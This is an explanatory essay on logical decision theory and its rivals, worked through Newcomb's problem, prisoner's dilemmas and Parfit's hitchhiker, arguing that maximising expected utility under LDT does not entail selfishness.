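# Does logical decision theory tell people to be selfish?

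## What does logical decision theory claim?

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories of rational choice. They all hold that an agent should choose as if deciding what its decision procedure outputs, wherever someone runs that procedure or predicts its result. Arbital, an explanatory website that favors LDT, describes this as choosing "as though you were choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm". LDT competes with two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under CDT, an agent should judge an act by what the act itself causes, and under EDT, by what learning of the act would indicate about the world.

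LDT is about a rather narrow part of a decision, and we need to know which part to judge whether the theory recommends selfishness. Some readers conclude that it does, because its best-known examples involve people who want money or want to stay alive.

### Expected utility

All three theories start from the same calculation. An agent can perform any of several acts, and each act may lead to various outcomes. The agent attaches a probability to each outcome. A utility function then ranks the outcomes by number: the more the agent wants an outcome, the higher its number. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the products, and the sum is the act's expected utility:

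EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

The sign Σ means "add up over all the outcomes". If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, a ticket with a 30% chance of $100 and a 70% chance of nothing has an expected utility of 30, so a sure $40 is better. All the puzzles below use dollars for utility in this way, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) do in *Functional Decision Theory*, the fullest statement of one version of LDT.

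Almost everyone in the field agrees that a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, which depends on how likely each outcome is given the act. They disagree about what "given the act" means.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published the puzzle that exposed the disagreement. An agent has two boxes in front of her. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted she would one-box. By the time she chooses, nothing she does can change what is in the boxes.

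People who take only one box tend to end up rich. But taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains. Each of these facts has led many people to think the answer is obvious.

The predictor need not be anywhere near perfect for the puzzle to arise. Let *p* be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxers then receive 1,000,000*p* on average. Two-boxers are sure of $1,000 and get the million only when the predictor has erred, so they average 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*). One-boxing comes out ahead when

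1,000,000*p* > 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 2,000,000*p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 0.5005. A predictor who is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time, hardly better than a coin, is enough.

However, this derivation lets the chance of a full box vary with the agent's choice, even though the choice has no effect on the box. The three theories disagree about whether a rational agent may calculate this way.

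### Three ways to suppose a choice

Write *a* for an act, *o* for an outcome and *U* for the agent's utility function. The rules are then:

- EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)
- CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)
- LDT: EU(*π*) = Σ P(*Q* = *π* ▷ *o*) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | *a*) is an ordinary conditional probability. It is how likely the agent would consider the outcome *o* if she learned that she had done *a*.

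The "do" in the causal rule comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, one draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, sets the act to *a* by hand, erases the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes only what lies downstream. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* repeats a stock pair of sentences that shows how this differs from an evidential calculation. The evidential calculation works like "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did", which is plainly true because Kennedy was shot. The causal one works like "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have", which is a claim about a changed history that most people doubt.

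In the LDT rule, *Q* is the whole decision procedure the agent is running, and *π* is a policy, which assigns an act to each situation she might observe. P(*Q* = *π* ▷ *o*) is the probability of the outcome *o* on the supposition that, as a matter of logic, *Q* outputs *π*. The triangle marks this supposition, which differs from both ordinary conditioning and a causal intervention on an act. The agent finds the best policy and then does whatever it assigns to what she observes.

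The three lines are otherwise identical, including the function *U*. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote on this point, holds that rival decision theories disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate her acts, and do not compete as theories of value.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent who follows EDT takes one box. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would be 99% confident that it was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would see only a 1% chance of the million, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

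Under CDT, the agent's choice does not affect what is in the box. The probability *q* that the box is full is therefore the same for both options, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth more for every value of *q*. A competent predictor can follow this reasoning, so the CDT agent usually opens an empty box and leaves with $1,000.

An LDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as evidential decision theory, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, but for a different reason. The predictor decided whether to fill the box by working out what her decision procedure would output. If the procedure outputs "one box", then an accurate forecast of it was also "one box". She therefore treats the forecast as varying with her procedure's output, and takes one box.

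Yudkowsky and Soares call this link *subjunctive dependence* and explain it with pocket calculators. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's result, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine the different result on both screens. If both calculators also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and imagining one of them green gives no reason to imagine the other green. When an LDT agent imagines her own output changing, she also imagines the change in everything that depends on the same computation, but not in things that match only by coincidence.

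### The Prisoner's Dilemma, and a copy for an opponent

Predictors of this sort are rare, but people often reason alike. In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a 2018 collection on the subject, Spencer lists monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas as places where realistic versions of the problem might arise.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two accomplices in separate cells. Each faces a year in prison. Each may betray the other ("defect"), which takes a year off the betrayer's own sentence and adds two years to the accomplice's, or stay silent ("cooperate"). Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* turns the years into positive payoffs, with the first player's given first:

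| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | $2, $2 | $0, $3 |
| First player defects | $3, $0 | $1, $1 |

If the second player cooperates with probability *p* whatever the first player does, the first player can expect 2*p* dollars from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, dollars from defecting. Defecting is therefore better by $1, whatever *p* is. Two players who both reason this way get $1 each, though both would prefer the $2 each would have got if they had both cooperated.

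In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) keep the story but make the players identical deterministic agents, each aware that the other is an exact copy. A CDT agent still defects. Her act has no effect on the copy's, so her expected payoff is still 2*p* + 1 if she defects and 2*p* if she cooperates. An LDT agent considers what the decision procedure they both run will output. She gets $2 if it outputs "cooperate" and $1 if it outputs "defect". She ignores the $3 and $0 outcomes because a single procedure can't give two different answers to the same question, so she cooperates. An EDT agent also cooperates, because her cooperating would be excellent evidence that the copy does too.

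David Lewis, a defender of two-boxing, argued in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy in the predictor's role. As with the predictor, the match need not be exact. Soares and Fallenstein suggest an opponent who makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite choice otherwise. Cooperating is then worth an average of 0.9 × $2 = $1.80, and defecting 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20. With a general match rate *m*, cooperating is worth more when 2*m* > 3 − 2*m*, or when *m* is above 75%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% in Newcomb's problem because the $1 gained by defecting is large relative to the $2 gained if the opponent cooperates.

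### Where LDT and EDT part

LDT and EDT have recommended the same choice in every case so far, but Arbital uses a case about a cat to show how they differ.

The story assumes that toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, makes people fonder of cats. Researchers once thought it did, but the finding may not have held up. An agent meets a friendly cat that a vet has certified free of the parasite, so petting it cannot infect her. But people who pet cats are more likely to be infected already. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* values good health at $100, infection at $0, and petting the cat at an additional $1. Suppose 20% of people who pet the cat are infected, compared with 10% of those who don't.

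An EDT agent values petting the cat at 0.8 × $100 + $1 = $81 and abstaining at $90, so she leaves the cat alone. She forgoes a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about something already settled. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". Under CDT, the prior 10% chance of infection applies to both acts, so petting is worth $91 and abstaining $90.

The LDT agent also pets the cat. Unlike the forecast in Newcomb's problem, the infection did not come from modelling her decision procedure, so her chance of infection is the same whatever the procedure outputs. Petting the cat therefore leaves her a dollar better off. She expects $91 rather than $90 if the chance is 10%, and $81 rather than $80 if it is 20%. EDT treats the infection and the forecast alike, because both correlate with the act.

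If everyone were an LDT agent, everyone would pet the cat, and petting would no longer correlate with infection. Arbital therefore has to assume a mixed population of EDT and LDT agents in which, by chance, those who pet the cat are infected more often. The LDT agent reasons that if people like her had not petted cats, the statistics would have been different but her own health would have been the same.

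Ellery Eells defended EDT in 1984 by arguing that an agent who notices her urge to pet the cat already has the bad news, so she learns nothing more by petting it. This "tickle defence" works for the cat problem and for the older puzzle about smoking and cancer, which philosophers more often use to test EDT. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT with this defence also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim that an agent who follows LDT's single rule can both win the million and pet the cat.

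### Choosing policies

The LDT rule ranks policies, while the other two rank acts, and the difference matters in some cases. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put in the million only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing two full boxes. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, because they can already see the money and leaving the $1,000 would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of it. An LDT agent instead compares policies as she would have before looking. If the predictor is again right 99% of the time, "Leave the $1,000 if both boxes are full, take it if the million is missing" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. "Always take both" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She adopts the first policy and follows it even when she sees that both boxes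 are full. Parfit's hitchhiker, a story about paying one's rescuer after the rescue, has the same structure.

Many people who accept one-boxing in the original problem refuse to follow LDT here. The agent gives up a certain $1,000 to follow a policy whose benefit she can already see. Defenders reply that agents disposed to take the extra money rarely see the million, and that a rational agent should do what she would earlier have committed herself to doing.

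### The members of the family

A small group, mostly computer-science researchers, developed much of this theory in letters and workshops and published it later. Precursors include the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 argument for choosing among overall plans and Drescher's 2006 work.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in "Towards a New Decision Theory", an August 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. In UDT, the agent chooses a whole policy from the standpoint she held before observing anything, as in the transparent-box case, and evaluates it as the output of an algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein credit Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2010 and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn in 2012 with independently reaching the idea of varying the algorithm's output.

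Yudkowsky's version, timeless decision theory, keeps Pearl's causal diagrams but adds nodes for logical facts, including the output of the agent's own procedure. The agent applies Pearl's "do" operation to that node instead of to her physical act. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from that node to both her choice and the predictor's forecast, so the two change together.

Proof-based decision theory uses formal proofs instead of diagrams. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that some policy leads to that outcome if the agent's algorithm outputs it, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the best outcome on the list is $1,001,000, but no policy provably yields it. The next is $1,000,000, which one-boxing provably yields,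 so the procedure chooses one-boxing. Working code exists for simple agents of this kind. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code, a program may follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other cooperates". When two such programs play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each program's cooperation depends on proving the other's.

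In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stated logical decision theory in a general form that they named functional decision theory (FDT). For simplicity, their equations rank acts given an observation, but they say they prefer the form that ranks policies, as the formula above does. Arbital treats FDT as the most general logical decision theory, and the timeless and proof-based theories as special cases that are complete within their scope.

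### What is missing

The general theory is incomplete because no one has a general account of the triangle, that is, of what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it does not give. As a matter of logic, a procedure with given inputs has only one output, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. When an LDT agent compares one-boxing with two-boxing, she must therefore suppose at least one thing that is as impossible as a wrong sum. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles, and writers on LDT call them logical counterfactuals. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their equation has weaker foundations than the causal one, since Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment and nobody has done as much for logical structure. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT.

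The difficulty appears in both special cases. The diagram method works once someone supplies the diagram, but drawing one from scratch requires finding every place in the world where the agent's procedure is at work, including copies in another programming language and opponents who reason from a rough model of the agent. The proof method has trouble because anything follows from a contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", which wins the worst of three prizes. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", the statement "if it outputs Medium, it wins the top prize" is also provable, and a search that tries "Medium" early will recommend "Medium". This problem disappears when the search examines its own choices instead of another program's, but that hardly settles what "would have happened" means.

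Defenders of LDT reply that people handle such reasoning tolerably well in practice. Mathematicians, for example, work out what would be the case if an unproved conjecture were true and if it were false, although one of the two is always impossible. Defenders also reply that causal theorists have often taken their own counterfactuals for granted. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), a preprint from outside the LDT camp that tries to rebuild decision theory on the structural equations of modern statistics, makes a similar complaint, that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as rules of thumb and not as mathematical objects. Still, CDT can fall back on Pearl's method, and LDT has no counterpart to it. This does little harm in textbook puzzles, where the writer stipulates who copies or predicts whom. But when two people merely think somewhat alike, LDT gives no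 figure until someone judges how strong the connection between them is.

### Its standing among philosophers

No large survey has asked philosophers about LDT by name, but the 2020 PhilPapers survey asked about Newcomb's problem. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the survey, which covered around 2,000 philosophers and 100 questions. According to a forum summary, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the Newcomb question accepted or leaned towards one-boxing, and 39% two-boxing. Among the 48 specialists in decision theory, the figures were 21% and 73%. EDT also recommends one-boxing, so the 21% doesn't measure support for LDT. The 73% is more informative, despite the small sample, because it shows that most of these specialists reject the answer that every member of the LDT family gives.

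Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in the field. One referee of the longer paper by Yudkowsky and Soares recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. The referee then published the objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*, to explain why the account struggles to gain acceptance in academic philosophy and why, in the referee's view, it is wrong.

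More recent work is only peripherally about the theory. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), presented at the Amsterdam Colloquium, a conference on logic and language, addresses the problem of impossible suppositions. In *Reflective choice* (2025), Spohn proposes a new decision rule for situations that change over time. The 2026 preprint on causal modelling surveys the competing schools and still treats EDT and CDT as the two most important.

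## Does maximising utility mean being selfish?

Many people take "maximise your utility" to mean "do what is best for yourself". On that reading, a rational agent under LDT is selfish, because she maximises her expected utility and her utility is her own good.

An agent's utility need not be her own good, so maximising it need not be selfish. Logical decision theory does tell agents to maximise expected utility, and it would be selfish if utility meant the agent's own good. But causal and evidential decision theory would then be selfish too, because they use the same utility function.

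### What "utility" came to mean

This misreading goes back to early writing on utility. Hammond recalls in *Rationality in Economics* that Jeremy Bentham wrote of maximising pleasure minus pain, and that early economists tried to treat utility as measurable. One of them, Francis Edgeworth, wrote in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Sen opens *Rational Fools* (1977) with this remark, but points out that Edgeworth didn't believe it of real people, whom he thought "for the most part" impure egoists.

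In the 1930s economists stopped trying to measure utility. John Hicks and Roy Allen showed in 1934 that the theory of consumer demand needs only the order in which a consumer ranks bundles of goods. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began to infer how consumers rank things from what they choose. After that, "utility" could mean a numerical record of a ranking rather than an amount of pleasure or well-being.

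The theorem behind the modern use is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from 1944. It concerns an agent who chooses between lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes, and it assumes four things about her preferences:

- She can compare any two lotteries.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
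- If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when the same chance of some third lottery is mixed into both.

Given these conditions, we can assign each outcome a number so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The numbers are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

Suppose a mother cares only about her sick child. She ranks a full recovery highest, a partial recovery next and continued illness last. If we set the utility of full recovery at 1 and of continued illness at 0, we can find the utility of partial recovery by asking her what chance of full recovery, with continued illness as the alternative, would be just as good as a certain partial recovery. If she answers 70%, partial recovery has a utility of 0.7. Similar questions about sums of money would give a miser's utility function, because the four conditions don't restrict who benefits.

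The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions rule out some preferences, including circular ones. If a donor would rather fund a school than a clinic, a clinic than a library, and a library than a school, and will pay a dollar for each switch, then after three switches she is back to her original choice and has lost three dollars. A selfish shopper with circular preferences among three cars has the same problem. Hammond doubts that this "money pump" establishes that every rational agent must have orderly preferences, since the losses become large only if the agent keeps paying a substantial amount. This dispute is about the structure of preferences, and it arises for generous and selfish people alike. Soares and Fallenstein adopt the conditions only for simplicity, and hold that the problems of decision theory arise however one represents an agent's preferences.

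### Three utility functions in one formula

In the LDT rule, EU(*π*) = Σ P(*Q* = *π* ▷ *o*) × U(*o*), an agent's ends appear only in U(*o*). Let *w* stand for how well things go for someone in the outcome *o*. Three quite different people could then fill in the function as follows:

- Selfish agent: U(*o*) = *w*(herself)
- Impartial agent: U(*o*) = the sum of *w* over everyone, herself included
- Parent devoted to one child: U(*o*) = *w*(the child)

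A variant of Newcomb's problem shows what difference this makes. The transparent box holds a dose of medicine that the agent's child needs. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 for the agent if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected her to take only that box. Otherwise it is empty. Anything she leaves behind vanishes. The medicine is worth as much to the child as $2,000,000 would be to the agent, no amount of money can buy another dose, and the agent's money would not help or harm the child or anyone else.

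An agent who takes only the opaque box has a 99% chance of the million and no chance of the medicine. An agent who takes both has a 1% chance of the million and is sure of the medicine. These probabilities are the same for all three people, but the expected utilities are not:

| Agent | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Choice under LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 990,000 | 10,000 | Opaque box only |
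| Impartial | 990,000 | 2,010,000 | Both boxes |
| Devoted parent | 0 | 2,000,000 | Both boxes |

The devoted parent gives up an expected $980,000 for her child, which is rational under LDT. If the medicine only eased a cold and was worth $100, the impartial agent would switch to taking only the opaque box, because its expected value to her would be $990,000, against $10,100 for both boxes. The parent would still take the medicine. In each case, LDT links the agent's procedure to the forecast, but the values are the agent's own.

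Before he had published any version of LDT, Yudkowsky argued in a 2008 post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that rational agents should "win", and immediately denied that this makes them self-centred. An agent whose utility function includes other people should "win their happiness". He also retold Newcomb's problem with a daughter who has a disease that kills 90% of patients. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. Yudkowsky expected readers who were comfortable taking both boxes for money to hesitate here, where the reason for taking only one box is to save a daughter.

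### Two kinds of egoism, and a truism

The word "egoism" covers a claim about how people behave and a claim about how they should. Psychological egoism is the claim that people always act, in the end, for their own good. Rational egoism is the claim that they have most reason to do so. One can accept either without the other. For example, someone might think that everyone is selfish and that this is foolish, while a rational egoist might think that most people care too much about others to be rational.

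Both differ from the truism that an agent acts on her own preferences. Expected utility theory requires only something like this truism, and a person's preferences can be about anyone.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a case he calls My Heroic Death, in which he chooses to die painfully to save several other people. He knows the facts, is thinking clearly and is doing what he most wants. He also knows that the choice is worse for him, since if he refused he would feel no lasting remorse and the rest of his life would be well worth living. A rational egoist would call this choice irrational, but Parfit thinks it is rational because a desire to save others is no less rational than a bias in one's own favour. An LDT agent with Parfit's preferences would make the same choice.

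Parfit also has a more theoretical argument against rational egoism, which Chappell sets out in *Parfit's Ethics*. Rational egoists hold that a person should care equally about all parts of her own future, but not that she should care equally about everyone. They ask why she should sacrifice her interests for other people, but she could just as well ask why she should sacrifice her present interests for the person she will be in thirty years. If the egoist replies that pain feels just as bad whenever it comes, it also feels just as bad whoever has it. Parfit concludes that rational egoism is an unstable compromise between a view that starts from what the agent wants now and a view that is impartial between people. According to Chappell, philosophers now overwhelmingly reject rational egoism.

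### The self-interest theory and the present-aim theory

Parfit calls rational egoism the Self-interest Theory, or S. It gives each person one ultimate aim, that her life go as well as possible for her. He contrasts it with the Present-aim Theory, or P, which starts from what a person wants when she acts. P has three versions. On the Instrumental version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, which for Parfit include her projects and other aims. The Deliberative version appeals instead to the desires she would have if she knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. On the Critical version, which Parfit prefers, some desires are irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required.

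S and P often conflict. A composer may want above all to write a masterpiece, knowing that the effort will make her life worse. According to S, she should stop, but on the Instrumental version of P, she should carry on if that would best fulfil her desires.

LDT is closest to the Instrumental version, because it takes the agent's utility function as given and deals with how to maximise it. The match isn't exact, because the usual formulation of LDT excludes circular preferences, which Parfit treats as a defect only under the Critical version. Also, in updateless versions of LDT, the agent evaluates a policy from a standpoint earlier than the moment of action, whereas P is explicitly about present desires. This difference doesn't matter in the standard puzzles, where the agent's desires stay the same throughout. A believer in S could also use LDT by letting U measure how well her own life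 goes, but the instruction to define U that way would come from S.

Parfit distinguishes P, under which people act on their present desires, from the Egoism of the Present, a kind of selfishness confined to the present moment. In his example, someone in agony can endure one more minute, after which it will stop for good, or press a button that stops it at once but lets it return within minutes and last for fifty years. If all that mattered were the quality of her present state of mind, she should press the button. Under P she need not, because her present desires can include a strong desire to avoid fifty years of agony, just as they can include a desire for someone else's happiness.

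The Instrumental version owes most to David Hume, who held that someone who prefers "the destruction of the whole world" to a scratched finger does not go against reason. In the same passage, he says the same of someone who chooses their own total ruin to prevent the slightest unease of a complete stranger, and of someone who prefers their own lesser good to their greater good. People who quote the first example often take it as a defence of selfishness, but if reason has no authority over ends, it can't require selfish ones.

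### "But it is still the agent's own utility"

Someone who accepts all this may still insist that the devoted parent is selfish, because she maximises *her* utility and wouldn't help her child if she didn't want the child to be well.

This objection confuses who has a preference with whom the preference is about. The parent's preference is her own, but it is about her child. If having a preference were enough to make someone selfish, everyone who acts for a reason would be selfish, and the word would no longer distinguish a miser from someone who gives everything away.

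Sen calls this move "definitional egoism". An economist watches someone choose *x* over *y*, infers that she prefers *x*, and defines her utility as a number that is higher for whatever she prefers. Unless her choices are inconsistent, she then appears to maximise her own utility, even if she is what Sen calls a "raving altruist". Sen notes that the philosopher and bishop Joseph Butler argued against such definitions in sermons published in 1726. Parfit likewise objects that psychological egoism becomes trivial when its defenders make it true by definition.

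The original argument therefore fails on either meaning of "own good". If the phrase means the agent's welfare, the premise that her utility is her own good is false. If it means whatever she prefers, the premise is true, but the conclusion is only that an LDT agent pursues what she prefers.

Game theorists routinely describe their agents as "self-interested", which readers who don't know the technical definition will naturally take to mean selfish. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in their game theory course slides, *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, that the term does not mean "that they want to harm others or only care about themselves". It means only that an agent has "its own description of states of the world that it likes" and acts on it. By this definition, a nurse who spends her life treating the poor is self-interested.

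### Sen on sympathy and commitment

A more serious defence of the link between utility and selfishness is psychological. Perhaps the altruist helps in order to relieve the distress that other people's suffering causes her. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment, and *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example. It is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, and commitment if knowing this doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

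Sen regards action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, because the agent's own welfare depends on how others fare. But commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", and he thinks that much of traditional economics depends on treating choice and welfare as identical. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, read him as distinguishing three types of motivation: sympathy, commitment and narrow self-interest.

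Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that interpreters have oversimplified sympathy and that altruism can go with either sympathy or commitment. This seems right. A person who feels sick at the thought of torture may also think it wrong. She may be trying to help the victims, with her own relief as a by-product, so the fact that she feels better afterwards doesn't show that she helped in order to feel better.

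If commitment exists, it is a counterexample to the claim that utility is welfare, but that alone doesn't make it a counterexample to expected utility theory or LDT. An agent committed to stopping torture ranks outcomes without torture higher, even when her own welfare would be the same, and her utility function can record that ranking.

But some of Sen's other examples challenge the idea of a utility function itself. In one, a polite guest likes cake but never takes the largest slice. She takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. If the outcomes are just slices of cake, no single ranking fits both choices, because she chose medium over small the first time and small over medium the second.

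The usual reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Schwarz, a philosopher who writes on decision theory, observes that people who offer such counterexamples generally assume that utility depends only on material goods. If the guest also cares about manners, then "the medium slice, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice, the largest on offer" are different outcomes. She can rank the first above the small slice and the second below it without contradiction.

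This reply works for the guest, but if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, any behaviour can be made to look consistent and the theory excludes nothing. Sen made a similar complaint about definitional egoism. A defender needs some independent reason to think that the guest cares about manners, such as what she says about them or how she behaves in other people's houses. Sen holds that there are such sources of information besides choice, and that a choice may reflect a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare may be only one. LDT inherits the problem of unlimited redescription from expected utility theory and adds nothing to solve it.

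### What LDT leaves uncriticised

LDT doesn't recommend selfishness, but it doesn't discourage it either. Nothing in the formula counts against an agent whose utility depends only on how things go for her, or against a sadist, or against someone who wants to count blades of grass all day.

Philosophers who think that reason limits our ends regard this as a gap. For Kantians, a rational agent must treat other people as ends in themselves and never merely as means, whatever she happens to want. Someone who efficiently uses others for her own purposes therefore fails both rationally and morally. The economist Hammond similarly argues, without appealing to Kant, that consistency is not enough for true rationality, which "surely restricts what it is reasonable to maximize".

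Parfit's best-known example is a man with Future-Tuesday Indifference, who cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would knowingly choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. At the time he chooses, his ranking can satisfy all four of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. If the Tuesday operation were the prize in Newcomb's problem, an LDT agent with this utility function would take one box to get it. Parfit thinks the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

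In *On What Matters* (2011), Chappell reports, Parfit went further and held that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, whether or not they now care about it. Those who think that all reasons come from desires seem unable to agree, because on their view a person with no present desire to avoid the agony has no reason to avoid it. David Sobel replied in 2011 that they could add a principle that a reason someone will have later gives her a reason now. The person will want the agony to stop when it comes, so under this principle she already has a reason to prevent it. Chappell answers that this would at most give her a reason to *act*, and wouldn't explain why she has a reason to *want* to avoid the agony, which was half of Parfit's claim.

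Defenders of LDT can accept Parfit's claim about agony without changing their theory. They can say that ethics determines which ends are worth having, and LDT shows how to pursue them. A follower of Parfit could insist that a rational agent's utility function give weight to her future agony, and then apply the LDT formula as before. This division is harder to accept for a Kantian, who wants to use reason to test the principle a person acts on as well as the outcomes she aims at. Either way, anyone who wants to call selfishness irrational needs an argument beyond LDT. Even Parfit did not always call it irrational. In 1984 he wrote that someone with no concern for others was deplorable, but perhaps not irrational.

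## Why are its standard examples about selfish people?

Logical decision theory doesn't specify what an agent should want, but nearly all the characters in its best-known examples care only about their own money or survival. Parfit's hitchhiker is a good case for asking why, because the usual version explicitly describes both characters as selfish.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit tells a milder version than the one LDT's defenders use. He is driving through a desert at midnight when his car breaks down. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, payable when they arrive. He is "transparent", meaning a blush or his tone of voice always gives away a lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would break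 his promise. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

Parfit argues that the man can't simply decide to keep his word, even though that decision would get him home, because he already knows he won't keep it. If he could sincerely make the decision, he would no longer be a person who is never self-denying.

In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a selfish traveller is running out of water and will soon die. The driver, Paul Ekman, is equally selfish and has spent his life studying the tiny facial movements that reveal dishonesty. He will take her into town if she can honestly say that she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He wouldn't bother to sue her, so she will pay only if she chooses to. Arbital's introduction for economists values her life at $1,000,000, meaning that she would pay $1,000 to avoid a 0.1% risk of death.

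If she follows causal decision theory, she would refuse to pay once in town, because paying costs $1,000 and refusing can't put her back in the desert. She can work this out while she is still in the desert, so when the driver asks whether she will pay, she can't honestly say yes. He sees this in her face and leaves her to die. If travellers could control their expressions, as a causal theorist might advise, a driver who understood them would not treat their faces as evidence.

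An agent who follows evidential decision theory dies too. In town she would already know that she had been rescued, so paying would bring no further good news.

Under LDT, the traveller asks what her decision procedure should output for the situation "I am in town and owe the driver $1,000". That output determines whether she pays. It also determines what she expects in the desert that she will do, which is what the driver sees in her face. Let *r* be the probability that he reads her correctly, and count death as zero. Her two policies are then worth:

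- Pay in town: *r* × ($1,000,000 − $1,000)
- Refuse in town: (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000

If the driver is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $989,010 and refusing is worth $10,000. Paying is the better policy whenever the driver's accuracy, *r*, is above about 50.03%, so the driver only has to be slightly better than chance. The LDT agent promises to pay, gets her lift, and hands over the money in town.

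Parfit drew a different lesson from his story, which he used to test the Self-interest Theory, his name for rational egoism. The story shows that someone who never acts against her own interests can do worse than someone trustworthy. Parfit denied that this refutes the theory. Under the theory, it is rational for her to make herself trustworthy if she can, because her life will go better, but the payment itself is still irrational.

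To show that this combination is acceptable, Parfit describes a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Under LDT, by contrast, paying is rational even for a selfish traveller. She doesn't first have to acquire a disposition to act irrationally, because the same calculation that gets her the lift also leads her to pay. The dispute with Parfit is about whether to evaluate the payment separately from the rescue, and both sides assume that the traveller is selfish.

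The same problem can arise for an institution that nobody would call selfish. Arbital compares the traveller to a central bank that wants markets to believe it won't rescue reckless banks. This belief has benefits beforehand, but once a large bank is failing, those benefits are in the past and a rescue seems much more convenient. Investors who foresee this won't believe the warning. In practice, as Arbital acknowledges, a central bank's reputation and repeated dealings with the market also matter.

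### An agent who cares about one thing

Many readers will say they would pay the driver because they had promised to. Arbital acknowledges this in a note and then asks the question again about an ideal selfish agent. A traveller who cares more about her word than about $1,000 pays under all three theories, so her choice can't be used to tell them apart. A kind driver would spoil the example too, since he would rescue her whether or not he expected payment.

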